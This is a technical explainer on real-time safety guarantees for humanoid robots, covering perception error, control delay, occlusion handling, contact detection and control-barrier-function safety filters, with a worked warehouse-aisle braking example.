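# Real-time safety guarantees for humanoid robots under perceptual uncertainty: what current control and verification methods can promise

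## What makes a humanoid hard to keep safe, and what would a guarantee say?

A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with a trunk, two arms, usually a head and, in most designs, two legs. Manufacturers offer humanoids for factories, warehouses, hospitals and homes, which are all laid out for human bodies. Prather and Keller (2025) counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. The average model stood 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, and nearly all had a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

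Some humanoids have already hurt people. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), describes three cases from public shows in China. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face; she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance and given a wrong command. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked down an elderly spectator. Witnesses in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* gave a slightly different account, in which the spectator ran into the robot while trying to get out of the way, and both fell. In June 2026, another robot hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick during a martial arts display in Urumqi. None of the three sites had a solid barrier between the robot and the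 audience.

What an engineer could have promised those spectators beforehand depends on how the machine turns sensor readings into movement.

### From sensors to motors

A humanoid observes its surroundings with cameras and, on some models, laser scanners. It tracks its own movement with encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit, often in the pelvis, which measures acceleration and rotation. The American manufacturer Figure adds cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips that register a force of three grams, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*.

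The *state* is the set of quantities, such as positions and speeds, that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment. No sensor measures the whole state, so a program estimates it from the sensor readings. The difference between this *state estimate* and the true state is the *perception error*. If the cameras miss a person altogether, that also counts as perception error.

The *policy* is the program, today often a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into movement commands. For tasks given in words, it is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Some policies go straight from pixels to joint movements without an explicit state estimate, so any separate safety check has to make its own. The *nominal command* is the policy's output before such a check. The term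 also covers a human operator's command, which matters for cases like Xiangyang.

Below the policy sits the whole-body controller, which keeps the robot balanced while carrying out the command and sets a target angle for every joint. (In some designs one network does both jobs.) A small control loop at each motor then pulls the joint towards its target. The usual rule is

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × measured joint speed,

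where Kp and Kd are fixed numbers. The first term acts like a spring and the second like a shock absorber.

Lower layers usually run faster. In *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), a VLA produces ten short movement sequences a second, which the software streams to a whole-body controller at 50 steps a second. Fifty updates a second (50 Hz) is a common rate for the middle of the stack. *RAPID* (2026) pairs it with motor loops at 1,000 Hz, *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) with a motor interface at 500 Hz, and *SENTINEL* (2025) with motor loops at 200 Hz. Figure runs its middle layer at 200 Hz and a learned balance controller at 1,000 Hz. The rates differ because large vision-language models respond slowly, while a body that has to keep its balance needs frequent feedback with little delay (*LeVERB*, 2025).

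### Why a late decision can be as bad as a wrong one

A standing robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum. Once a push starts it tipping, the tilt grows exponentially. The feet can resist by shifting pressure towards the edge of the soles, but the soles are short, which limits how much they can resist. In *Hold Before You Step*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) calculated that if the robot starts to resist L seconds late, the largest push it can absorb without taking a step shrinks by the factor e^(−ωL), where ω describes how fast the pendulum tips. For the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid used in much of this research, ω is 3.79 per second, so every 10 milliseconds (ms) of delay reduces the largest push it can absorb by about 3.7%.

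They then simulated the G1 and gave its controller the true force of each push, but late or with random errors added. Of 12 pushes near the limit, the robot held its stance against 10 when the information arrived immediately or 10 ms late, but only 3 when it arrived 20 ms late. The drop is steep because a difference of a few per cent decides the outcome this close to the limit. Random errors of 20 newtons reduced the robot's ability to hold its stance by a comparable amount, even with no delay. A robot that cannot hold its stance takes a step, which may save its balance but may also put a foot where a person is standing.

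A humanoid tolerates far less control delay when walking than when standing. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations in which a remote server controlled a humanoid over a mobile network. The robot tolerated a constant delay of 40 ms while balancing but only 3 ms while walking. Moving the fast feedback onto the robot and leaving only the slow calculations on the server raised the limits to 90 ms for balancing and 25 ms for walking.

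Delay also affects how the robot responds to other people, and most of it occurs outside the neural network. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured each delay on a two-armed robot. The camera's time stamp lagged the real scene by 17.7 ms, the image took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer, the neural network (a VLA) needed 61.6 ms, and the arms needed 15.3 ms to follow. The total is about 127 ms, excluding network transfer and queueing. In that time, a person walks 20 cm at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the standard for positioning safety sensors. The robot also carries out one sequence of movements while the model computes the next, so the later movements in a sequence are based on even older images. Wu and colleagues cut the model's share to 22 ms, but the other 66 ms remained.

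A delay does less harm if the designers knew about it. On a catching task in *Reflex* (2026), the success rate of a camera-guided humanoid controller fell from 88.4% to 60.9% as the total delay grew from 40 to 120 ms. Another controller, trained with varying delays and given exact object positions instead of images, did best with a delay of 60 ms (91.9%) and worse with none (82.7%), because it had learned to compensate for a lag that was no longer there. For a safety argument, an upper limit on the delay may therefore be more useful than a low average.

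### Four ways to injure a person

The most obvious hazard is collision, in which a moving arm, leg or trunk strikes someone who is free to recoil. In crushing, the robot presses the person's hand or chest against a wall, a shelf or another part of the robot, so the person cannot recoil. Safety standards treat the two separately, as transient and quasi-static contact. According to the review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 kept the older methods for both unchanged.

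The robot can also fall on someone. Prather and Keller warn that a machine weighing more than 60 kg can trap whatever is underneath, and they name toddlers and elderly people in particular. Unlike the collaborative arms that already work beside people without a fence, a humanoid can hurt a bystander it was neither touching nor approaching. It can also drop what it carries. Under guidance for robot grippers, a loss of power should not make the gripper drop its load, which is hard to ensure when the whole robot may fall too.

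Measures against one of these hazards can bring on another. A very abrupt halt may prevent a collision and topple the robot.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes such physical events from what it calls operational hazards, such as sensor failures and stale state estimates. It also distinguishes injuries caused by an unsafe plan from those caused by a sound plan carried out too late. This second distinction matters in practice because a sound plan will pass a check even if the robot then carries it out too late.

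### What a fence does for an industrial arm

Industrial arms can also strike and crush people, and many are much stronger than a humanoid. Factories addressed this by caging the arm and cutting its power when someone enters. Because the arm is bolted to the floor, it stops harmlessly. Three things make this approach difficult for a humanoid.

A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so the power cut that makes a robot arm safe makes a walking humanoid fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, regard this as the root of the certification problem.

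A humanoid also moves among people. A fence protects people even in the dark or when no camera has recognised them. Without one, the distance between robot and person depends on the state estimate, including any perception error in it.

Finally, its policy is learned. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a neural network of ten million parameters, trained entirely in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Engineers can't search those parameters the way they would search code for the line that raises a leg, so the evidence has to come from tests, from mathematical analysis of the network, or from a separate program that checks its commands. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid's stability depends heavily on its control algorithm, and that untried combinations of task, robot and environment make the range of necessary tests almost impracticably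 broad. Engineers call it *distribution shift* when a system meets situations that differ from those of its training or calibration.

### The five parts of a guarantee

"The robot will not touch a person" is a wish until someone fills in five parts:

- the property promised, in terms that someone could measure (does a sleeve count as a person, and does it count if the person walks into the robot?);
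- the model of the robot, meaning the description of how it moves and the largest *disturbance* allowed, where disturbance is the gap between how the model predicts the robot will move and how it does move;
- the assumptions about perception;
- the time covered, which may be one control step, one encounter, an hour or for ever;
- the strength, which may be certain, probable or supported by a sample.

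The assumptions are the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (2020), a study of how to verify robot programs, notes that every verification depends on an assumption about the environment, which robotics software usually leaves implicit. The paper makes its own assumptions explicit. Its proofs assume worst-case limits on sensing and motion errors, and they do not cover the software that interprets camera and laser data.

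Four kinds of guarantee recur in the field. They fill in the five parts differently.

| Kind | Property | Model of the robot | Perception | Time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | the robot never leaves a set of safe states | equations of motion, disturbance below a stated limit | error below a stated limit | often unlimited | certain, if the assumptions hold |
| Probability bound | the robot stays in the safe states | equations of motion, often with random disturbances | errors follow a stated probability distribution | a stated period or encounter | probable, with a stated minimum |
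| Statistical estimate | the failure rate lies below a stated figure | none; the real or simulated robot runs the trials | conditions in use resemble those of the trials | per trial or per hour | supported by a sample, with a stated confidence |
| Reliability rating | a safety function works when someone needs it | failure rates and wiring of its components | the sensor detects what its specification covers | per hour of operation | probable, as dangerous failures per hour |

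A worst-case guarantee that the robot never touches a person would read something like this: "If the estimated distance is never wrong by more than 10 cm, and the robot follows its model to within the stated disturbance, then the robot and the person never come into contact." Sun, Chen and colleagues state a guarantee of this kind for the Unitree G1 in *SPARK*, though they omit the detailed proof and refer to earlier work from which it can be derived. They define the *safe set*, the states that count as safe, with a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in all others. Here h is the distance to the person minus a required minimum. When the robot gets too close, a *safety filter*, a program that changes the nominal command as little as possible, steps in. Control barrier functions are another common way to build such a filter. The guarantee is that a robot that starts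 inside a suitable part of the safe set never leaves it. In the demonstrations, the robot drew its arm back when a person's hand came close, then returned to its task.

The model describes walking by three speeds (forwards, sideways and turning) and adds 17 joints in the arms and waist, but leaves out the legs. The collision check compares spheres around the robot's arm joints with spheres around the person's hands, and the basic equations do not include perception error. The guarantee can therefore hold in full for this model without covering a fall or a kick like the one in Xiangyang.

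With a probability bound, the guarantee becomes "If perception errors follow the stated distribution, the probability that the robot touches a person during one encounter is at most 0.001." Because the bound covers only one encounter, a robot that passes 200 people a day could touch one every five days on average and still meet it. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that safety-critical uses need probabilities below one in a hundred million, whereas nearly all published methods stop at one in a thousand. Using recorded highway traffic and synthetic data, they found that existing models of human behaviour either assumed the wrong distribution or needed infeasible amounts of data to reach probabilities that low. Their evidence comes from drivers rather than warehouse staff, but it is hard to see why people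 on foot would be easier to predict in such rare cases.

A statistical estimate is based on counted outcomes. For example, if a robot touches nobody in 3,000 trial encounters, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it touches someone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. The 95% describes the test, because a robot with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a touch less than 5% of the time. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) uses a related method for robots that navigate with learned perception. It uses a finite sample of environments to adjust the output of an obstacle detector until the whole system, from sensor to action, meets a safety tolerance chosen by the user. The method assumes only that engineers can draw independent samples of environments from the same source, but a robot that moves to another warehouse, or works in the same one during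 the Christmas season, may already violate that assumption.

A reliability rating applies to a *safety function*, which is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes near. An example of such a guarantee is "The function that stops the robot when a person crosses the light beam fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours." The standard ISO 13849-1 groups these failure rates into performance levels from a to e. The rating does not cover the robot's policy, and it is not enough on its own to determine whether the beam is far enough away for the robot to stop in time.

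A guarantee that is certain for a model without legs may protect a person less than one that is only probable for the actual robot, even though "certain" sounds like the strongest of these words. There is no common scale for comparing the two guarantees.

### The warehouse aisle

An example makes the four kinds easier to compare. A humanoid walks at 1.0 m/s along a warehouse aisle towards a person. It can brake at 1.5 m/s², starts braking 0.2 s after it should, and must stay at least 0.5 m away from the person. Prather and Keller list physical safety in crowded aisles among the main risks of warehouse work. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular product. The 0.2 s delay covers the whole chain from camera to motor. It is longer than the 127 ms total from Wu and colleagues' measurements because that total leaves out network transfer and queues.

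The calculations treat the robot as a point moving along the floor. This *reduced-order model* includes position and speed but leaves out the arms, the legs and balance. The distance of 0.5 m is the property promised, while the speed, braking rate and reaction time are part of the model. The other three parts of the guarantee are still open: how wrong the robot's distance estimate may be, how long the promise must hold, and whether it must be certain, probable or supported by a sample.

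## What does the robot know about its surroundings, and how wrong can it be?

The humanoid in the aisle can brake in time only if it has detected the person and estimated their distance roughly correctly. Its sensors measure brightness, laser echoes, joint angles and forces. Software has to find a person in these data and then calculate where that person is, and either step can go wrong.

### What the sensors measure

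A camera measures the colour and brightness of light from each direction, which gives a good bearing on a person but no distance. Software has to infer the distance, for instance from how tall the person looks or where their ankles fall on a map of the ground. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) tested both approaches on videos filmed from above by fixed cameras in two outdoor pedestrian areas. Typical position errors were 1.72 m and 1.39 m using apparent height, and 0.59 m and 0.51 m using the ground map. Sideways error stayed between 0.20 and 0.26 m whatever the method, so nearly all the difference was in depth. Cameras also need light, and a manual check of 300 frames in *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, found that the detector missed more people at night than by day.

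A depth camera estimates the distance at each pixel, either by comparing two images taken side by side or by sending out infrared light. With two images, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it is about four times as large for a person twice as far away. Blank surfaces have no features to match between the two images, and strong sunlight can drown out the infrared light.

A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses as they travel to a surface and back. It works in the dark and is usually accurate to within a few centimetres. But glass lets the pulses through, very dark cloth returns little light, and at long range a thin arm can fall between two beams. Simpler models scan a single horizontal plane, so a scanner at ankle height doesn't detect an outstretched hand.

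Other sensors measure the robot's own body. Software adds up the readings of the inertial measurement unit over time to get speed and position. Errors add up too, so a constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the acceleration becomes a position error of 2.5 m after ten seconds. The robot therefore has to keep correcting the result with other sensors.

Joint encoders are far more precise, although they can't register a slipping foot or a bending part. They also show how far the body lags behind its commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator steered the arm of a Unitree G1 next to two electrical switches, while a safety filter was meant to keep the tool at least 50 mm from the wrong one. The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 mm, but the encoders showed the arm at 49.04 mm. Both distances are to a model of the switches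 that the robot built from its head camera before the trial, so an error in that model would not have shown up in either.

Force and torque sensors measure the load on a wrist, an ankle or a joint. They detect a person only after contact with the robot.

### How large are the errors in practice?

At close range, depth sensors do much better than a single camera. The powered wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) used two depth cameras to estimate pedestrians' positions. Tape-measure checks at known points showed that the estimates were mostly within 10 cm, with a largest error of about 18 cm. *Real-time Recognition of Human Interactions from a Single RGB-D Camera* (2025) reports typical errors within 20 cm in five scenarios.

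*PhysHSI* (2025) gives a comparable measurement for a humanoid, but the robot was locating an object rather than a person. From far away, its estimate was off by 0.35 m, mainly because an operator had marked the object's position by hand in the lidar data. The error fell to 0.05 m at about 2.4 m, once the robot's camera could read a printed marker on the object. That smaller error may not apply to people in a warehouse, who do not usually wear such markers.

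These figures describe only the people or objects that the software found. In Taiwo and Ekechi's two scenes, the detector found 43% and 26% of the people. Those rates are unusually low because the researchers had not retrained it for the view from above, and a robot's own cameras would probably do better. But misses also outnumber false alarms in easier conditions. *Robust Dynamic Object Detection in Cluttered Indoor Scenes via Learned Spatiotemporal Cues* (2026) used lidar to find people walking among up to 31 obstacles. More than 98% of its detections were correct at every level of clutter, but misses were frequent where objects partly hid a person or stood so close that the software merged the two. Misses also outnumber false alarms in the night-time frames in *MobileOcc*. Engineers can usually lower a detector's threshold to miss fewer people, but the robot will then stop more often when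 nobody is there.

### Combining two sensors

Most robots combine several sensors, which engineers call *sensor fusion*. Its basic tool is a weighted average in which the more precise reading counts for more. Suppose a lidar puts the person in the aisle at 3.00 m, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its random error) of 0.10 m. A camera puts them at 3.40 m, with a standard deviation of 0.30 m. Each reading gets a weight of one divided by its standard deviation squared:

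- lidar: 1/0.10² = 100
- camera: 1/0.30² ≈ 11.1

The lidar therefore has 90% of the weight and the camera 10%, so the combined estimate is 3.04 m. Its standard deviation is 1/√(100 + 11.1) ≈ 0.095 m.

A *Kalman filter* repeats this calculation over time. It predicts where the person should be now from their last estimated position and speed, then averages the prediction with the new reading in the same way. It can bridge short gaps in detection, but its predictions soon become poor. In one of Taiwo and Ekechi's scenes, the typical error grew from 0.64 m when predicting 0.4 s ahead to 1.46 m at 2 s. When the researchers extrapolated from hand-marked positions instead, the errors were only 0.05 m and 0.39 m. Most of the error came from poor measurements of people's positions, and little from people changing course.

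In the aisle example, the camera improves the precision by only half a centimetre. A second sensor is more useful when it works where the first one fails. Chen, Huang and Cho (2026), in *Dynamic Object Detection and Tracking in Construction*, fitted a four-legged robot with a lidar and a fisheye camera and had it accompany a person laying bricks. The lidar software recognised people by their movement, so it tended to lose anyone who stood still. Adding the camera raised the number of position estimates from 1,038 to 2,061. It also raised the average distance error from 0.18 to 0.30 m, partly because the system now kept estimates for a person who was barely moving. This is probably a good exchange for safety, since a robot can allow for an extra 12 cm of error but not for a person it has stopped detecting.

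The weighted average assumes that the two errors are independent. If they always rise and fall together, the combined standard deviation in the example is 0.12 m, which is worse than the lidar alone, but the formula still gives 0.095 m. If both readings are 10 cm too long, the average is also 10 cm too long.

### When both detectors miss the same person

The assumption of independence matters far more for missed people. If two detectors each miss 1% of people and their failures are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. A robot that stops whenever either detector reports someone would then miss a hundredth as many people as a robot with one detector, although it would also stop for both detectors' false alarms.

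Now suppose that one person in 1,000 is crouching or standing in glare, and that both detectors miss everyone in that situation. Even if their other misses are independent, the pair now misses about 0.11% of people, eleven times as many as before. A third detector with the same weakness only reduces this to about 0.10%, and adding more like it can't bring it below that. Engineers call misses that share a cause in this way *common-cause failures*.

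*Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two ready-made detectors with different designs did not find a single person in laser scans from a crane. Detectors retrained on such scans found far more people, so the unfamiliar viewpoint was the likely cause. Running the two ready-made detectors side by side would still have missed everyone.

General AI models also tend to fail on the same images and questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from three companies on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. More than half of the questions were about images. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models went wrong, although the models had little trouble with its three variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single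 try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and partly hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures.

The researchers had chosen questions that some earlier model got wrong, and none of the 18 models was a dedicated person detector, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. Still, the clustering suggests that a second model from another company may not fail independently of the first. A lidar and a camera are a better pair, because glare that blinds the camera leaves the lidar unaffected. They still share some causes of failure, such as a stack of pallets between the robot and a person.

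Independence also takes many trials to demonstrate. Engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a joint miss to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a pair misses fewer than one person in 10,000.

### Which errors have an upper limit?

A worst-case proof needs a number that the perception error never exceeds. Whether anyone can supply that number depends on the kind of error.

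| Kind of error | In the aisle | Is there a trustworthy upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Successive readings scatter around the true distance | Only with a probability attached, since a rare large error remains possible |
| Constant offset | Someone has knocked the camera 1° out of line, which shifts a person 4 m away by 7 cm | Yes, after calibration, for as long as nothing moves |
| Delay | The position is 0.2 s old, and the person has walked 32 cm since | Yes, if the robot checks the age of its data and reacts when they are too old |
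| Missed detection | The software does not register the person | No limit in metres, only a miss rate under stated conditions |
| Wrong identification | The software takes the person for part of a rack, or confuses two people | No, but the harm is small if the robot treats every unknown object as a possible person |
| Occlusion | The person is standing behind a rack | Yes, for where someone could be hiding and how soon they could come out |

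For noise, engineers often take the largest error from their tests as the limit. The 18 cm from the wheelchair is such a figure. It holds for the points where the researchers put their tape measure, and a different floor, coat or light could produce a larger error. (Conformal prediction, a statistical method that a later section explains, turns such test errors into a limit with a stated probability.)

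Delay includes the time between readings. The robot in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) received pedestrian positions 15 times a second but sent speed commands 50 times a second, so about three commands in a row relied on the same position. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 11 cm between readings.

If a robot detects a person but may misplace them by up to 18 cm, it can compensate by keeping 18 cm more distance. It can't do this for a person it fails to detect, because that person is missing from the state estimate. The function h that defines the safe set then measures only the distance to other detected people, if there are any.

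Taiwo and Ekechi's results show how little a margin can do about this. They placed simulated robots in their recorded scenes and counted the moments when a person was within 0.5 m of a robot. In the first scene, a robot that relied on the best position estimates would have carried on in 56.7% of those moments. An extra margin of two standard deviations reduced the share to 37.9%. But in 33.0% of the moments the robot had no position for the person at all, so no margin could have brought the share below that. In the second scene, the margin reduced the share from 77.5% to 65.2%, and no margin could have reduced it below 64.2%.

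The guarantees of safety filters also depend on perception. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, prove that their filter keeps a robot arm from colliding, provided that perception never underestimates the size of an obstacle. The proof therefore does not cover a person whom perception misses entirely.

A robot can avoid relying on recognition by keeping its distance from every solid surface. A person the software fails to recognise still reflects laser light, so the robot will stay away from them too. This protects people while the robot walks down an aisle, but it doesn't work when the robot has to reach into a shelf and touch things.

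### People the robot cannot see

In *Factorized Spatio-Temporal Convolutions for Human Pose Estimation from Planar Lidar* (2026), a service robot used planar lidar to help find people nearby. When one person stood behind another, the robot found only the nearer one, because the software can report at most one person along each laser ray. A robot can allow for the second person without detecting them by keeping track of the space it cannot see.

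The robot divides the floor into cells and traces each laser beam to the surface where it ends. The cells that the beam crossed are free, the cell where it ended is occupied, and the cells behind that one remain unobserved. Chen and colleagues used a grid of this type, with 0.3 m cells, to detect movement. The robot guards against hidden people by assuming that someone is standing in every unobserved area and may step out at any moment. At each time step, it extends these areas by the distance a person could have walked since the last scan, then removes the parts that the new scan shows to be empty.

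In the aisle, the nearest hidden area might be a gap at the end of a rack. In the worst case, a person comes out of it at 1.6 m/s straight towards the robot. The robot, walking at 1.0 m/s, needs 0.2 s to react and 0.67 s to brake, and covers 0.53 m in that time. The person covers 1.39 m. With the required 0.5 m between them at the end, the hidden area must be at least

0.53 + 1.39 + 0.5 = 2.42 m

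away. If the gap is only 1.5 m away, the robot has to slow to about 0.48 m/s. In return, it will be standing still before the person comes within 0.5 m, whether or not anyone was there. The promise fails if the person runs, and it does not cover someone who walks on into the stationary robot.

The method slows the robot at every rack end, though a person is almost never there. Designers can ignore gaps too small for a person, but then they have to decide the smallest person to allow for. A humanoid also creates hidden areas itself. A box in its arms can block the head camera's view of the floor in front of its feet, where a small child could be standing. The method also depends on marking cells free only when they are empty. If dark clothing returns no echo, the map must leave the cells along that beam unobserved, because marking them free would treat the space the person occupies as empty.

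### Contact as the last source of information

If perception fails completely, the robot detects a person only when they collide. It can do this without touch sensors. A program uses the joint torques and a model of the robot's masses to calculate how its momentum should be changing, then compares this with the momentum calculated from the measured joint speeds. An outside push creates a difference between the two, and the program reports contact when that difference passes a threshold. A push on one part of a limb loads only the joints between that part and the trunk, so the program can identify which part was hit by finding the outermost joint that shows a difference.

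How well this works depends on the accuracy of the torque values. Many robots estimate torque from motor current, which needs no extra sensor, but friction and play in the gears distort the estimate. To avoid this, Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, put torque sensors at the joints and a force sensor at the base of the limb. On a two-jointed arm, they located contacts to within a centimetre and measured the force to within 0.2 newtons. On a legged robot, the program must also separate the force of the ground from that of a collision, which they showed only in simulation.

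According to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), making a contact detection program more sensitive lets it react sooner but also amplifies noise, which can cause false alarms. If a false alarm makes a humanoid stop abruptly, the robot could fall.

Reaction times to contact vary widely. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) measured 9 to 58 ms from contact to detection on a parallel robot, in which several arms move one platform. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a wheeled robot with torque sensors in its drivetrain took 105 ms. A robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 10 cm in that time. *SafePR* (2025) also includes the time the robot takes to retreat. In 72 tests, a planar parallel robot using only motor currents and joint angles ended collisions within 50 ms and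 released clamped objects within 250 ms.

How much such a reaction helps depends on when the force peaks. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026) write in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot's inertia governs the first 10 to 20 ms of an impact and that no feedback can lower the initial peak. A fast reaction can still relieve any crushing that follows. However, *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lowering the first peak on a Unitree G1 wearing touch-sensitive fabric patches. The two results are compatible if the surface is soft, because a flexible layer can delay the peak to a few tens of milliseconds after contact. Most humanoids on the market have hard shells and would probably not get this delay.

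Wang and colleagues had the robot swing its arm down onto a box. The signal from the patches bypassed the policy and reached the motors within 10 ms. Adding a 20 ms delay, roughly that of a policy running at 50 Hz, raised the first peak in force from 14.3 to 21.6 newtons and more than doubled the total impulse (force added up over time).

The reflex bypasses the policy, but the robot still needs the policy for balance, and ordinary training teaches the policy to resist sudden disturbances. Without special training to prevent this, the policy worked against the reflex, and the struck part stayed withdrawn by only 6.7 cm, compared with 11.1 cm with that training. The patches cover the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and the tops of the feet, so the reflex doesn't trigger if the robot hits someone with its head or upper arm.

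## How does a safety filter override an unsafe command?

Suppose for now that perception is perfect, meaning that the robot detects everyone and its state estimate always equals the true state. The policy can still output a command that would take the robot too close to the person in the aisle, so the safety filter has to change that command before it reaches the motors.

The filter uses the policy's command but not its inner workings, so a proof about the filter holds for any policy, including a learned one. The proof still depends on the robot model and the choice of safe set.

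### The condition that keeps the robot in the safe set

Filters based on control barrier functions (CBFs) start from a model of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the command. The term f(x) describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly the command affects it.

The safe set contains all states in which h(x) is zero or more. A set is *forward invariant* if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. The basic condition for this is that h must not be falling wherever h = 0, which *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. On its own, this condition does not restrict the robot until it reaches the edge of the safe set, where it may have to react very abruptly. Some later methods never allowed h to fall, so the robot could not walk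 towards a person at all, even from the far end of the aisle.

The modern CBF condition lies between the two:

h′ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with a fixed number γ. Then h may fall quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A function h counts as a CBF if at least one available command meets this condition in every state.

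This condition keeps the robot in the safe set by limiting how fast h can fall. The fastest fall it permits is h′ = −γh, whose solution, h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), approaches zero but never reaches it. Every command that meets the condition keeps h on or above this curve, so h stays positive if it starts positive. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise again.

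The rate of change h′ depends on the command through the model. Writing ∇h for the gradient of h (how h changes with each part of the state), the filter solves this problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_nom is the nominal command. Because u appears only linearly in the condition, the permitted commands all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the nominal command is on that side, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest point on the boundary. A problem with a squared cost and linear constraints is called a *quadratic program*, and ordinary computers can solve small ones in less than a millisecond.

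Ames and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant if h is a CBF, its gradient is never zero on the edge of the set, and the resulting command changes smoothly enough with the state. They also prove a converse for closed and bounded safe sets. If some controller can keep the robot inside such a set, then h satisfies the CBF condition for some α, so the condition is no stricter than necessary.

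### Braking in the aisle

If the person in the aisle example stands still, the state is the distance d to the person and the robot's speed v. The command u is the robot's acceleration, so u is negative when the robot brakes. The model is d′ = −v and v′ = u.

The obvious choice for the safe set, h = d − 0.5, does not work here. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so no command can influence it immediately. It would also count a robot as safe at 0.51 m and full speed, when it can no longer stop in time. The function has to include the braking distance:

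h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a),

with the maximum braking rate a = 1.5 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, braking takes 1.0²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.33 m, so h reaches zero at d = 0.83 m. That is the last point at which the robot can start to brake and still stop 0.5 m from the person.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used a function of the same form to keep a car in its lane. The function is the distance left to the edge of the lane minus the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways.

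In the aisle, h′ = −v − vu/a, and the CBF condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The table shows this limit for γ = 10 per second and a robot that reaches each distance at 1.0 m/s. The policy commands the robot to keep walking at the same speed, so u_nom = 0.

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect on the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.17 m | +16 m/s² | none |
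| 1.00 m | 0.17 m | +1.0 m/s² | none |
| 0.90 m | 0.07 m | −0.5 m/s² | gentle braking |
| 0.83 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² | full braking |

At 2 m, the limit is so high that every command the robot could carry out passes unchanged. The filter first intervenes at 0.93 m, 10 cm before the last possible braking point, and starts with gentle braking. With a larger γ of 100 per second, it does not intervene until 0.84 m, then brakes almost at full strength. With γ = 1 per second, it starts to slow the robot at 1.83 m. The safety guarantee is the same in all three cases. A small γ makes the robot take longer, but the sudden braking from a large γ jolts the robot and may upset its balance.

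### What can break the proof

A safety filter's guarantee holds only if the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires. Suppose the engineers had chosen h = d − 0.5 − 0.2v, which keeps the robot at least 0.2 s of walking away from the 0.5 m limit. This h does respond to the command, and it would be a valid CBF if the robot's braking were unlimited. At 1.0 m/s, h reaches zero at 0.70 m, where the condition requires braking at 5 m/s². The robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², so it stops 0.37 m from the person.

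Ames and colleagues encountered the same problem in a simulated cruise control. Their first function specified only a minimum time gap to the car in front, and the controlled car exceeded typical comfort limits for acceleration and braking. They then built the braking limit into h, as the aisle formula does. Such a formula is easy to find for a point moving along a line, but harder for an arm, because the available acceleration depends on the arm's pose, its load and the motion of the other joints.

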